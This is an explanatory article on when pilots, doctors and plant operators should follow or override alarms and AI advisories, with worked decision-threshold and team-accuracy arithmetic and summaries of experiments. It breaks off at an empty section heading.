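# When to Follow and When to Override AI Advisories in High-Stakes Work

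## What it means to follow or override an advisory

An advisory system is a machine that warns a person of a problem or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to that person. The warning or recommendation is called an advisory. Doctors, pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have worked with such systems for decades. A person follows an advisory by acting on it and overrides it by deciding against it, whether that means rejecting it, ignoring it or doing something else.

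FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a notice by the Swiss aviation regulator, describes an airliner whose collision-avoidance system detects a powered aircraft flying aerobatics below and instructs the crew to break off their approach to an airport and climb at once. Pilots call such an instruction a resolution advisory, and it usually comes from TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). According to FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the aircraft must begin to change its vertical speed within 5 seconds for the system to keep the two aircraft safely apart. The crew may not have seen the other aircraft, and an air traffic controller may have just told them to keep descending.

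A doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes a blood thinner, and the prescribing software shows a warning that the two drugs interact. She knows about the interaction and plans to test the patient's blood in three days. She has also seen dozens of alerts since morning. She can change the order or dismiss the warning with a click, and clinicians dismiss most warnings of this kind.

A pump stops during the night shift at a chemical plant. Within two minutes, the operator's screen fills with alarms for low flow, high temperature and high pressure. Most of them result from the stopped pump and need no separate action, but one might come from an unrelated fault. The alarms come without instructions, so the operator has to work out which ones matter.

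### Four outcomes and two errors

In each scene the advice is either right or wrong, and the person either follows or overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on the four possible outcomes. The table applies them to the drug alert.

| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Right decision: the doctor changes an order that would have harmed the patient | Under-reliance: the doctor keeps the order and the patient comes to harm |
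| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the doctor withholds a drug that the patient needed | Right decision: the doctor gives the drug and the patient benefits |

The two errors are over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means overriding correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues consider only choices between two options, where overriding wrong advice always leads to the right answer. When there are more options, a doctor who rejects an AI system's wrong diagnosis can still choose another wrong one.

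The table sorts decisions by how they turned out, which the person could not know at the time. In the table, a pilot who obeys a mistaken resolution advisory has over-relied on it, but obeying may still have been the sensible choice with five seconds to decide.

The table also doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. It counts a doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis alone as having followed good advice. Many experiments therefore ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards, which makes two measures possible. The adoption rate is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. The resistance rate is how often they keep their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. If a doctor starts out wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right and switches in 12 of them, her adoption rate is 60%.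 If she starts out right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong and keeps her answer in 7, her resistance rate is 70%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a person who always accepts the AI's answer has a perfect adoption rate and a resistance rate of zero.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the first measure, called RAIR, in 10 of them and the second, called RSR, in 9. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the method needs people to write down an independent answer first, which nobody does in much real work, and that people who do so may cling to that answer.

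A common reason for keeping a person in charge is the hope of complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Schoeffer and colleagues set a lower bar, requiring only that the pair outperform the AI alone. When the person is better than the AI, the pair can meet this lower bar and still do worse than the person alone.

### Alarms and silence

Many advisory systems are quiet most of the time, and people draw conclusions from the quiet as well. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated the two responses in 2004. Compliance means acting on an advisory when one appears. Reliance on silence means taking no action because none has appeared. The plant operator who opens a valve after a pressure alarm complies. The operator who leaves the pressure gauge unread because no alarm has sounded relies on silence. (Many authors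 call the second response simply "reliance", a word that others use for any following of advice.)

In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance, or acting on an alarm, while misses should weaken reliance on silence. Someone who hears an alarm needs to know the system's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true. If 90 of 100 alarms are false, this value is 10%, and a person who has learned this will be slow to respond. Missed events do not affect the value because no alarm sounds when they happen. When the system is silent, the person needs to know how often silence means that all is well, and only missed events lower that rate.

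Experiments support only part of this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials with no failure. Its silence always meant that nothing had failed, and the experimenters had told the students which kind of mistake to expect. Yet during silent trials they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. An alarm that missed failures appeared to weaken only students' reliance on its silence.

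Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same lopsided pattern in 2012. Sixty students searched blurred images for a particular digit after a red or green light indicated whether it was there. When a quarter of the red lights were wrong, the students gave no weight to the green ones, although 90% of the green lights were correct. Making the green light less accurate had no measurable effect on how they responded to red. One proposed explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but that looks weak in its simple form because the students learned after every image whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, and stop trusting the absence of an alarm at the first sign of any fault. These were small groups of students doing artificial tasks. If the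 pattern carries over to control rooms, a designer who accepts many false alarms to avoid misses will also lose much of the benefit of a quiet system, because operators will be less free to attend to something else.

### Bias, fatigue, trust and authority

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on how pilots and students use automated aids. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a simple flight simulation in which students had instruments they knew to be always accurate and a computer aid they knew to be fallible. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Skitka calls following such an instruction a commission error. In an omission error, the person overlooks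 a problem because the aid failed to report it.

The number of instructions the students obeyed does not show whether they never looked at the instruments or looked and discounted them. Usage of the term "automation bias" also varies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies it to over-reliance on automated systems in general. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports the bias in both experts and novices, and concludes that training and instructions do not prevent it.

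Alarm fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alarms, caused by too many alarms or too many false ones. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites a hospital where the monitors at 66 intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in one month. Most alerts from prescribing software and similar systems are clinically unimportant, and AHRQ warns that clinicians can come to ignore the critical ones along with the rest.

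The word "appropriate" matters in the definition because a high override rate does not by itself prove fatigue. A doctor who dismisses fifty pointless alerts is right to dismiss them all. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues note that researchers often blame fatigue for high override rates without defining it well, and they distinguish two possible mechanisms. One is overload, where the clinician has too much work and too many alerts to pick out the informative ones. The other is desensitisation, where the same alert appears so often that the clinician stops taking it in. The remedies would differ, since a hospital could treat desensitisation by suppressing only the repeated alerts.

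A nuisance alarm is one that requires no action in the situation where it sounds. It can still be accurate, as with the doctor's two drugs, which do interact. Nuisance alarms can also be hard to recognise at the time. The FAA objects to pilots calling unwanted resolution advisories "nuisance alerts" because a crew may be unable to tell in the moment whether the threat is real.

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how likely the advice is to be right in the case at hand. The usual reference is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that built on earlier work by Muir and others. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. In their example of too much trust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In their example of too little, operators in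 some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also ask how precisely trust reflects differences in performance, and whether it is specific to particular functions of a system. A radiologist with calibrated trust in this fuller sense would rely on an AI system for the kinds of scan it reads well and doubt it on the kinds it reads badly.

How people use an aid may not match what they think of it. The students in Skitka's simulation thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. They still obeyed most of its wrong instructions, so correcting their opinion of the aid would not have solved the problem.

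Rules on override authority set out who may set an advisory aside, under what conditions, and what record they must make. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instruction, must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and must report any departure from their clearance as soon as their workload allows. The FAA's guidance also makes an exception for a crew that has definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and can keep clear of it, but warns that the aircraft they see may be the wrong one.

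Pilots are held to the advisory this strictly because, when both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who goes against the advisory may fly into the path of a crew that is obeying. The doctor's override affects her own patient, and she can usually make it on her own judgement, sometimes after entering a reason.

### What the person can check

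Advisories differ in how much of their basis a person can inspect. The simplest is an alarm with a fixed threshold, such as one that sounds when the level in a tank passes a set mark. TCAS II, the version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives resolution advisories, works mainly on this principle. It estimates the seconds left until two aircraft are closest and issues an advisory when that time falls below a limit, which rises with altitude from 15 seconds a little above 1,000 feet to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. Anyone who knows the limit can understand why the alarm sounded, and in a plant the operator can compare the reading with a second instrument. But a fixed limit takes little account of context. For example, an aircraft climbing fast can set off an advisory even though its crew are about to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft.

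Statistical systems estimate a risk instead. ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system, uses a probability distribution over the other aircraft's position and speed, allows for uncertainty about what its pilot will do, and combines a table of precomputed penalties with calculations made in flight. The FAA reports that ACAS Xa issues fewer advisories than TCAS II for equivalent protection. Crews hear nearly the same words from either system, but no pilot could reproduce ACAS Xa's calculations in the cockpit.

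If a hospital has tested its sepsis risk score well, a score of 30% means that about 30 of every 100 patients with that score will develop sepsis. A doctor can check whether the inputs are correct and how the score has performed on past patients, but she usually cannot find out why a particular patient received that score. She may also know something about the patient that was not included in the calculation.

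A language model produces a recommendation with a written argument for it, and will answer questions about both. This gives the person using it much more to check, such as whether the facts match the patient's record, whether a cited guideline exists, and whether the conclusion follows. The argument can also persuade them to accept a wrong diagnosis, because the model can argue for one just as fluently, and the text may not reflect the process that produced the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that an AI system's prediction can be correct while its explanation is wrong, and vice versa. A mistake in the argument is therefore useful information for a doctor, but it doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis is wrong.

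Checking also takes time and attention. A pilot with five seconds can check almost nothing, whatever the system displays. AHRQ describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, often with limited insight into how a tool reached its conclusion, and doubts that people will review it consistently.

### Why the question has sharpened

As of late 2026, AI systems outperform the doctors who may overrule them on some tasks, including some kinds of diagnosis. The traditional case for letting people override machines assumed that the person was the better judge, which is no longer true on these tasks. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is wrong, and over all such disagreements the more accurate judge will be right more often. A person who routinely overrides a more accurate adviser therefore makes the results worse.

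In the experiment with red and green lights, the students would have done better in every condition by obeying the lights than they did by combining the lights with what they saw for themselves. The same comparison now arises for trained professionals, in work they are legally responsible for.

A system's average accuracy does not determine whether a person should follow a particular advisory. The pilot may be able to see the other aircraft, and the patient may have told the doctor something that is not in the record. The person has to judge whether there is good enough reason to think this advisory is wrong, given the time available and the consequences of wrongly following or wrongly overriding it. Those who design systems and write rules have to decide how to structure the advice, and the authority to override it, so that people override when they have such reason and rarely otherwise.

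Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and each has limits. Decision theory can identify what a person should do once the probabilities and consequences are known, but in practice they rarely are. In experiments, the researcher knows which advice was wrong, but 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used mainly lay people or crowd workers, many of them on tasks outside their expertise. Trials with doctors are closer to real practice, though they usually involve prepared cases and no patient at risk. Records from hospitals, cockpits and control rooms show what professionals do under pressure, but override logs seldom show which overrides were mistaken. Accident reports reconstruct single decisions in great detail and leave out the many times when the same decision did no harm. Mock-jury studies and current rules provide evidence about who takes the blame if an override turns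 out to be wrong, which a professional will also consider.

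## The arithmetic of following and overriding

Suppose a chemical plant has an alarm for dangerous rises in pressure, which occur on 1 occasion in 1,000. The alarm detects 99% of these rises and sounds falsely on 1% of safe occasions. Over 100,000 occasions there will be 100 rises, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound on 999 of the 99,900 safe occasions. The operators will hear 1,098 alarms in total, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is about 9%.

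The figure is low because the hazard is rare. Safe occasions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on safe occasions produces ten times as many false alarms as true ones. The hazard's rarity also makes silence a reliable sign of safety. Only one of the 98,902 occasions without an alarm involves a dangerous rise.

### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

An operator who ignored every one of these alarms would be right 91% of the time. Whether she should ignore them depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no hazard, such as a needless shutdown, and let M be the loss from failing to act when there is one. (M includes only the damage that acting would have prevented.) If the probability of a hazard is p, acting wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and doing nothing loses p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 −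 p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + M)

If M is a hundred times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The alarm raises the probability of a hazard to 9%, so the operator should act on it even though it is usually false. Acting on all 1,098 alarms wastes 999 C, while ignoring them all loses 99 × 100 C, or 9,900 C. She does not need precise figures, because at 9% acting is right whenever M is more than about ten times C.

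The rule entered medicine in 1975 with a paper by Pauker and Kassirer, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Their model, set out in *The threshold model revisited*, gives the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating have the same expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, with B in place of M and H in place of C.

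The threshold can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. An AI system that is right 70% of the time about both diseases would give a doctor enough reason to treat the malaria but far too little to start chemotherapy.

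### Adding what the person knows

The operator may have evidence that the alarm system lacks. Suppose a separate gauge shows normal pressure, and a normal reading is 20 times as likely when there is no hazard as when there is one. After the alarm, the odds of a hazard are 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. The gauge reading divides these odds by 20, which gives about 1 to 200, or a probability of 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold, so she is justified in overriding the alarm.

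To lower the probability of a hazard from 9% to 1%, the reading has to be about ten times as likely without a hazard as with one. If it is only five times as likely, the probability is still 1.9% and she should act. Higher stakes require stronger evidence. If M were a thousand times C, the threshold would be 0.1%, and even the reading that is twenty times as likely without a hazard would not justify an override.

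The evidence also has to be new. An operator who dismisses the alarm because it is usually false counts the false alarms twice, since the 9% already accounts for them. A sudden run of false alarms is new evidence, however, because it may mean that the sensor has broken. A high reading on a gauge wired to the alarm's own sensor does not confirm the alarm, because any error in the sensor will also appear on the gauge.

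Suppose the gauge reads normal on 80% of safe occasions and 4% of dangerous ones. An operator who acts on every alarm loses an average of 0.91 C per alarm to needless action. If she checks the gauge first and overrides the alarm when the reading is normal, she loses an average of 0.18 C to needless action and 0.36 C to hazards the gauge failed to show, or 0.54 C in total. Checking therefore reduces her average loss by 0.37 C, and is worthwhile if the losses it causes, including any harm from the delay, are smaller than that. For a pilot with five seconds to respond to a resolution advisory, the delay alone could do more harm than that.

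### Where the designer sets the alarm

The designer has to weigh the same two errors when deciding how high a reading should set off the alarm. Signal detection theory describes this choice. Sensor readings vary on both safe and dangerous occasions, and the two ranges overlap. In the standard version of the theory, the readings form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe occasions and one for dangerous ones. The distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations, shows how well the sensor separates danger from safety. Lowering the alarm's threshold catches more hazards and produces more false alarms, but leaves that distance unchanged. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same version to model the confidence of people and AI systems.

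In the pressure example, the peaks are 4.65 standard deviations apart and the threshold lies halfway between them. The table shows how the same sensor would perform at other settings over 100,000 occasions. It assumes that M is 100 C and that the operators act on every alarm.

| Hazards detected | Missed hazards | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 5,900 | 1.7% | 5,900 C |
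| 99% (the example) | 1 | 999 | 9% | 1,100 C |
| 96.7% | 3.3 | 239 | 29% | 570 C |
| 90% | 10 | 37 | 71% | 1,040 C |

The setting that detects 96.7% of hazards gives the lowest expected loss possible with this sensor. The alarm sounds when the reading alone implies at least about a 1% probability of a hazard, which is also the operator's threshold for acting. On average, 29% of the alarms are still true, because many of the readings that trigger them are well above the alarm threshold. Making the alarm more sensitive would add only alarms that are not worth acting on.

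The alarm in the example is therefore too sensitive, given the consequences of false alarms and missed events. An operator who knows only that it has sounded should still act, because she cannot tell weak alarms from strong ones. If the screen also showed how far the reading was above the limit, she could dismiss the weakest alarms. Alarm fatigue is another reason to avoid an oversensitive setting.

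*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how the designers of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, made this trade-off explicit. They assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. The penalties need careful tuning because they determine how many needless advisories the system will issue to prevent one collision.

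Better detection can reduce both errors at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X was safer and issued fewer alerts than the older TCAS.

### When two diagnosticians disagree

An alarm usually tells an operator about something she was not already considering, but a doctor who consults a diagnostic AI often has an opinion already. Suppose the AI is right about whether a patient has a disease 90% of the time and the doctor is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is as likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients.

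| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 260 patients, and the AI is right about 180 of them, or 69%. Both are wrong about another 20 patients, and because they give the same wrong answer, nothing prompts the doctor to look again.

If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI shares, the outcome depends on her adoption rate in the 180 cases where only the AI is right and her resistance rate in the 80 where only she is. This gives:

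team accuracy = 0.72 + 0.18 × adoption rate + 0.08 × resistance rate

If both rates are 65%, the team is right 88.9% of the time. That is almost nine percentage points more than the doctor alone, but slightly less than the AI alone, which is right 90% of the time. If both rates were 100%, the team would reach its maximum of 98%.

To match the AI, the doctor's correct overrides must make up for her mistaken ones, so 0.08 × resistance rate must equal 0.18 × (1 − adoption rate). If the two rates are equal, each must be 69%. If her resistance rate is 65%, she needs an adoption rate of 71%. If her adoption rate is 65%, she needs a resistance rate of 79%. Below an adoption rate of 56%, she cannot match the AI even if she never gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

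A doctor who cannot tell when the AI is right in a disagreement does best to follow it every time. If she follows it in a randomly chosen share q of disagreements, the team's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.10 × q, which is highest when q is 1. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a limit that holds whether or not the person's and the AI's errors are independent. With a 90% accurate AI, a person who follows it in fewer than 80% of all cases must do worse than the AI alone. That person would override it in more than 20 cases out of 100, and at most 10 of those overrides could be right, so more than 10 would be wrong.

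The doctor's 80% is an average, and she will be surer of some diagnoses than others. If half of the patients have the disease and the errors are independent, the odds calculation also works for individual diagnoses. The odds in favour of the AI's answer are 9 to 1. If the doctor is 95% sure of the opposite answer, and is right 95% of the time when she feels that sure, the odds in favour of hers are 19 to 1. Together these give odds of 19 to 9 in her favour, or a 68% chance that she is right. She should override the AI when she is more than 90% sure.

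Team accuracy counts all errors equally, though some are often worse than others. Suppose again that half of the patients have the disease. If the doctor thinks a patient has it and the AI's answer is no, the probability of disease is 31%. If failing to treat the disease is ten times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it, she should treat whenever the probability is above 9%. She should therefore treat this patient, even though the AI is probably right. In this example, she should treat whenever either of them gives a positive answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this rule "Diagnostic Alertness" and notes that it can be more accurate than full automation when a disease is common.

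### Formal conditions for complementarity

The main results of Campagner and colleagues concern complementarity. They first assume that the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Under that assumption, they prove that complementarity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- Human Correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
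- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more than half the time.

Human Correction alone is necessary and sufficient if the AI is more accurate than the person, and Algorithmic Correction alone is if the person is more accurate. In the example, Human Correction means that 0.08 × resistance rate is greater than 0.18 × (1 − adoption rate), so it is a general form of the break-even calculation. The doctor with both rates at 65% fails this test because she overrides the AI in 115 of 1,000 cases and is right in only 52 of them, or 45%.

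That doctor accepts correct advice more often than she rejects it, and rejects wrong advice more often than she accepts it. Campagner and colleagues call these two tendencies appropriate reliance, and prove that they alone do not guarantee complementarity. They also consider people who sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. A team with such a person achieves complementarity only if it gains more from settling disagreements than it loses, on net, from these changes of mind.

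Campagner and colleagues then examined data from seven clinical tasks in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. In three tasks, the final decisions were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and Human Correction failed. In one of those four, radiologists reading knee scans scored 76% alone and 77% with an AI that scored 80%. When the AI disagreed and they kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

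The paper attributes these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Its own counts better fit the explanation that the doctors overrode the AI too often. In all four tasks, they rejected correct advice far more often than they abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice (238 times versus 21 for the knee scans). In the three successful tasks, the doctors were more accurate than the AI from the start, so it was easier for them to succeed.

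The theorems tell a hospital what to count once it knows the right answers. They do not tell a doctor which answer to override.

### When both make the same mistakes

A blurred scan may mislead both the doctor and the AI, in which case their errors are not independent. Guo and colleagues give the formula for how often both are wrong. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the share of cases where both are wrong is 0.02 + 0.12 × the correlation between their errors. Team accuracy therefore cannot exceed 98% minus 12 percentage points times the correlation.

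With a correlation of 0.3, the ceiling is 94.4%. The AI is then right in 77% of disagreements, so the doctor's adoption and resistance rates must both reach 77% for her to match the AI's accuracy. The highest possible correlation at these accuracies is 0.67, when the doctor is never right about a case that the AI gets wrong. The ceiling is then 90%, and every override is a mistake. The counts in the seven clinical tasks imply correlations between about 0 and 0.37.

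The potential gain from choosing well between AI and expert judgments can be hard to realize. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of fine-tuned language models judged 56 of 89 management pitches correctly. The models, the majority of 48 experts, or both were right about 69. Always following whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 63% to 78%, but calculating that gain requires knowing the correct answers and provides no rule for choosing between the two.

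The doctor may also not know how accurate the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models this situation with a forecaster who combines her own estimate with the AI's and wants a guarantee that she will not do worse than if she ignored it. If she knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to the truth, any new information in them would help her. Without that knowledge, she can be sure of a gain if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are unrelated or opposite to hers.

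If the AI and the forecaster tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a more informative AI or a less reliable forecaster. Byun and Wilder require the greatest overlap in errors that the forecaster considers possible to be less than the AI's minimum informativeness multiplied by the share of noise in her own estimates. So if an expert's estimates contain little noise, there is little she can safely take from an AI that shares her mistakes.

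Byun and Wilder also compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a language model from 2025. Human and model errors correlated at 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and at 0.22 on predictions of social-science experiment results. Some correlation is expected, because everyone who fails to foresee a surprising outcome makes an error. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the guaranteed gains in accuracy remained small.

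Confidence alone cannot settle a disagreement between a person and an AI system. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider people and AI systems whose stated probabilities are accurate on average. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate person or system, unless it practically always defers to the same one. This can happen when the rule is to average the probabilities or to trust whoever is more confident.

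An AI's disagreement is itself evidence that the person may be wrong. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of her judgment in each of 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. If the AI disagrees with her in only six cases, including all five of her errors, she is right in just one of those six, even though she was 95% sure each time. Only a record of how past disagreements turned out would reveal this. The one exception, according to Peng and colleagues, is that a person who is never wrong when certain can safely override the AI whenever she is certain.

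### Broken legs

The best-known argument for overriding a formula also concerns near-certainty. The psychologist Paul Meehl made it in 1954, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula, because he almost certainly won't go, and broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may contain none.

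The formula puts the odds that he will go at 9 to 1, so to override it the observer needs a fact that is more than nine times as likely if he stays home as if he goes. A broken leg easily qualifies. If she has noticed only that he looks tired, which may be twice as likely if he is staying home, the chance that he will go is still 82%.

The usual reply is that people see broken legs too often. Meehl came to the same view, and argued in a 1989 review with Robyn Dawes and David Faust that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. Even a low rate of imagined exceptions can reduce accuracy. Suppose the formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg. A person who spots all 20 but also imagines a broken leg in 5% of the other cases will reduce accuracy from 90% to about 88%. To break even, she would have to cut that 5% to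 about 2.5%.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events.

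The judges in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* all worked in one US city, so the proportion who override well may differ elsewhere. The study is still evidence against both a general ban on overrides and general permission to make them. To know whether she overrides well, a judge would need to see how her past overrides turned out. Part of that record will always be missing, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

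## Simulator and laboratory experiments with alarms and advisories

Like records of bail decisions, records from hospitals and control rooms show what people did with the advice they received, but not what they would have done with different advice. If nurses respond slowly on a ward with many false alarms, the alarms may be the cause, but so could a shortage of staff. An experimenter can assign people to groups at random, give every group the same task and change only the alarm. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the alarm is the cause. But experiments are less realistic, because nobody can die in a simulator and the people in it expect something to go wrong.

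### False alarms and the next response

*Cry Wolf* (1984) collects the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's experiments on how a false alarm damages the credibility of the next one. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelled the threat. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear than the first time. In some experiments, volunteers could also protect themselves. They received three warnings before the shock and had three minutes to act, but most of those who acted did so at the first warning. These experiments are unusual in using even a mild shock, since the worst that could happen in most later experiments was a low score.

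In an experiment that James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton published in 1995, about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If 75% of the alarms were true, they responded to about 75%. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it lowers accuracy. If 75% of alarms are true and the false ones sound the same, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time.

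Dixon and colleagues had students track a target while watching a gauge, and measured how quickly they reported failures. In the group with frequent false alarms, 40 of the 72 alarms were true. After a true alarm, these students took an average of 1.69 seconds to report the failure, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm on the same trials. The unreliable alarm made students slower than having no alarm, apparently because they stopped to check the gauge. Students with this alarm were also worse than the unaided students at telling failures from normal readings, and they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

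A fourth group had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures but gave no false alarms. These students responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect alarm, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. But they knew in advance that it would miss failures, and the gauge failed about once a minute. An operator who has waited months for a failure would probably catch far fewer.

Eye movements fit the explanation that false alarms draw attention to the instruments. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked where people looked while they flew simulated drones. Participants who got many false alarms spent more time looking at the gauges the alarm was supposed to monitor and less time on their other tasks.

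But false alarms do not always do more harm than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to do a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better on both tasks with an alarm that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. Results from an extreme false-alarm rate, like the one in Dixon's experiment, may therefore be poor predictors of the effects of a moderate rate.

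How people respond to an alarm also depends on whether they can check it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with a simulated chemical plant in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants had no way to check, they ignored many of the alarms from the least reliable systems. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again when they had more work to do at the same time. A plant that cannot reduce its false alarms may therefore still keep its operators responsive by making each alarm quick to check and giving them time to do so.

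### The 70% estimate

The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth having is about 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. As Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management*, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, according to whether the aid had made performance significantly worse or better, and fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

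Rein and colleagues, working for the FAA, repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had used only its direction and statistical significance. The new line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

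The estimate also rests on very little evidence of harm. People did worse with an aid in only two of the 12 studies, one of them the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks. Without these two, there is no crossing point to estimate. The aid helped in every study where participants only had to spot the target, even one where just 23% of its alarms were true. Poor aids may do harm mainly when people have other work to do, but two studies from one group are not enough to establish that.

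Another problem is that reliability is defined as the share of all occasions on which the aid is right, including those when it correctly stays silent. This makes it almost useless as a measure for rare hazards. The pressure alarm in the earlier example is right on 99% of occasions, although 91% of its alarms are false. A broken alarm that never sounded would be right on 99.9% of them. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft for air traffic controllers. The tool was easily reliable enough when they counted many pairs of aircraft that had never come close to each other, but it fell far short when they excluded all such pairs.

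The 70% figure is therefore a poor standard for approving an alarm. A buyer would learn more by comparing how well operators perform with and without the alarm in a simulation that includes their other duties.

### Errors with reliable aids

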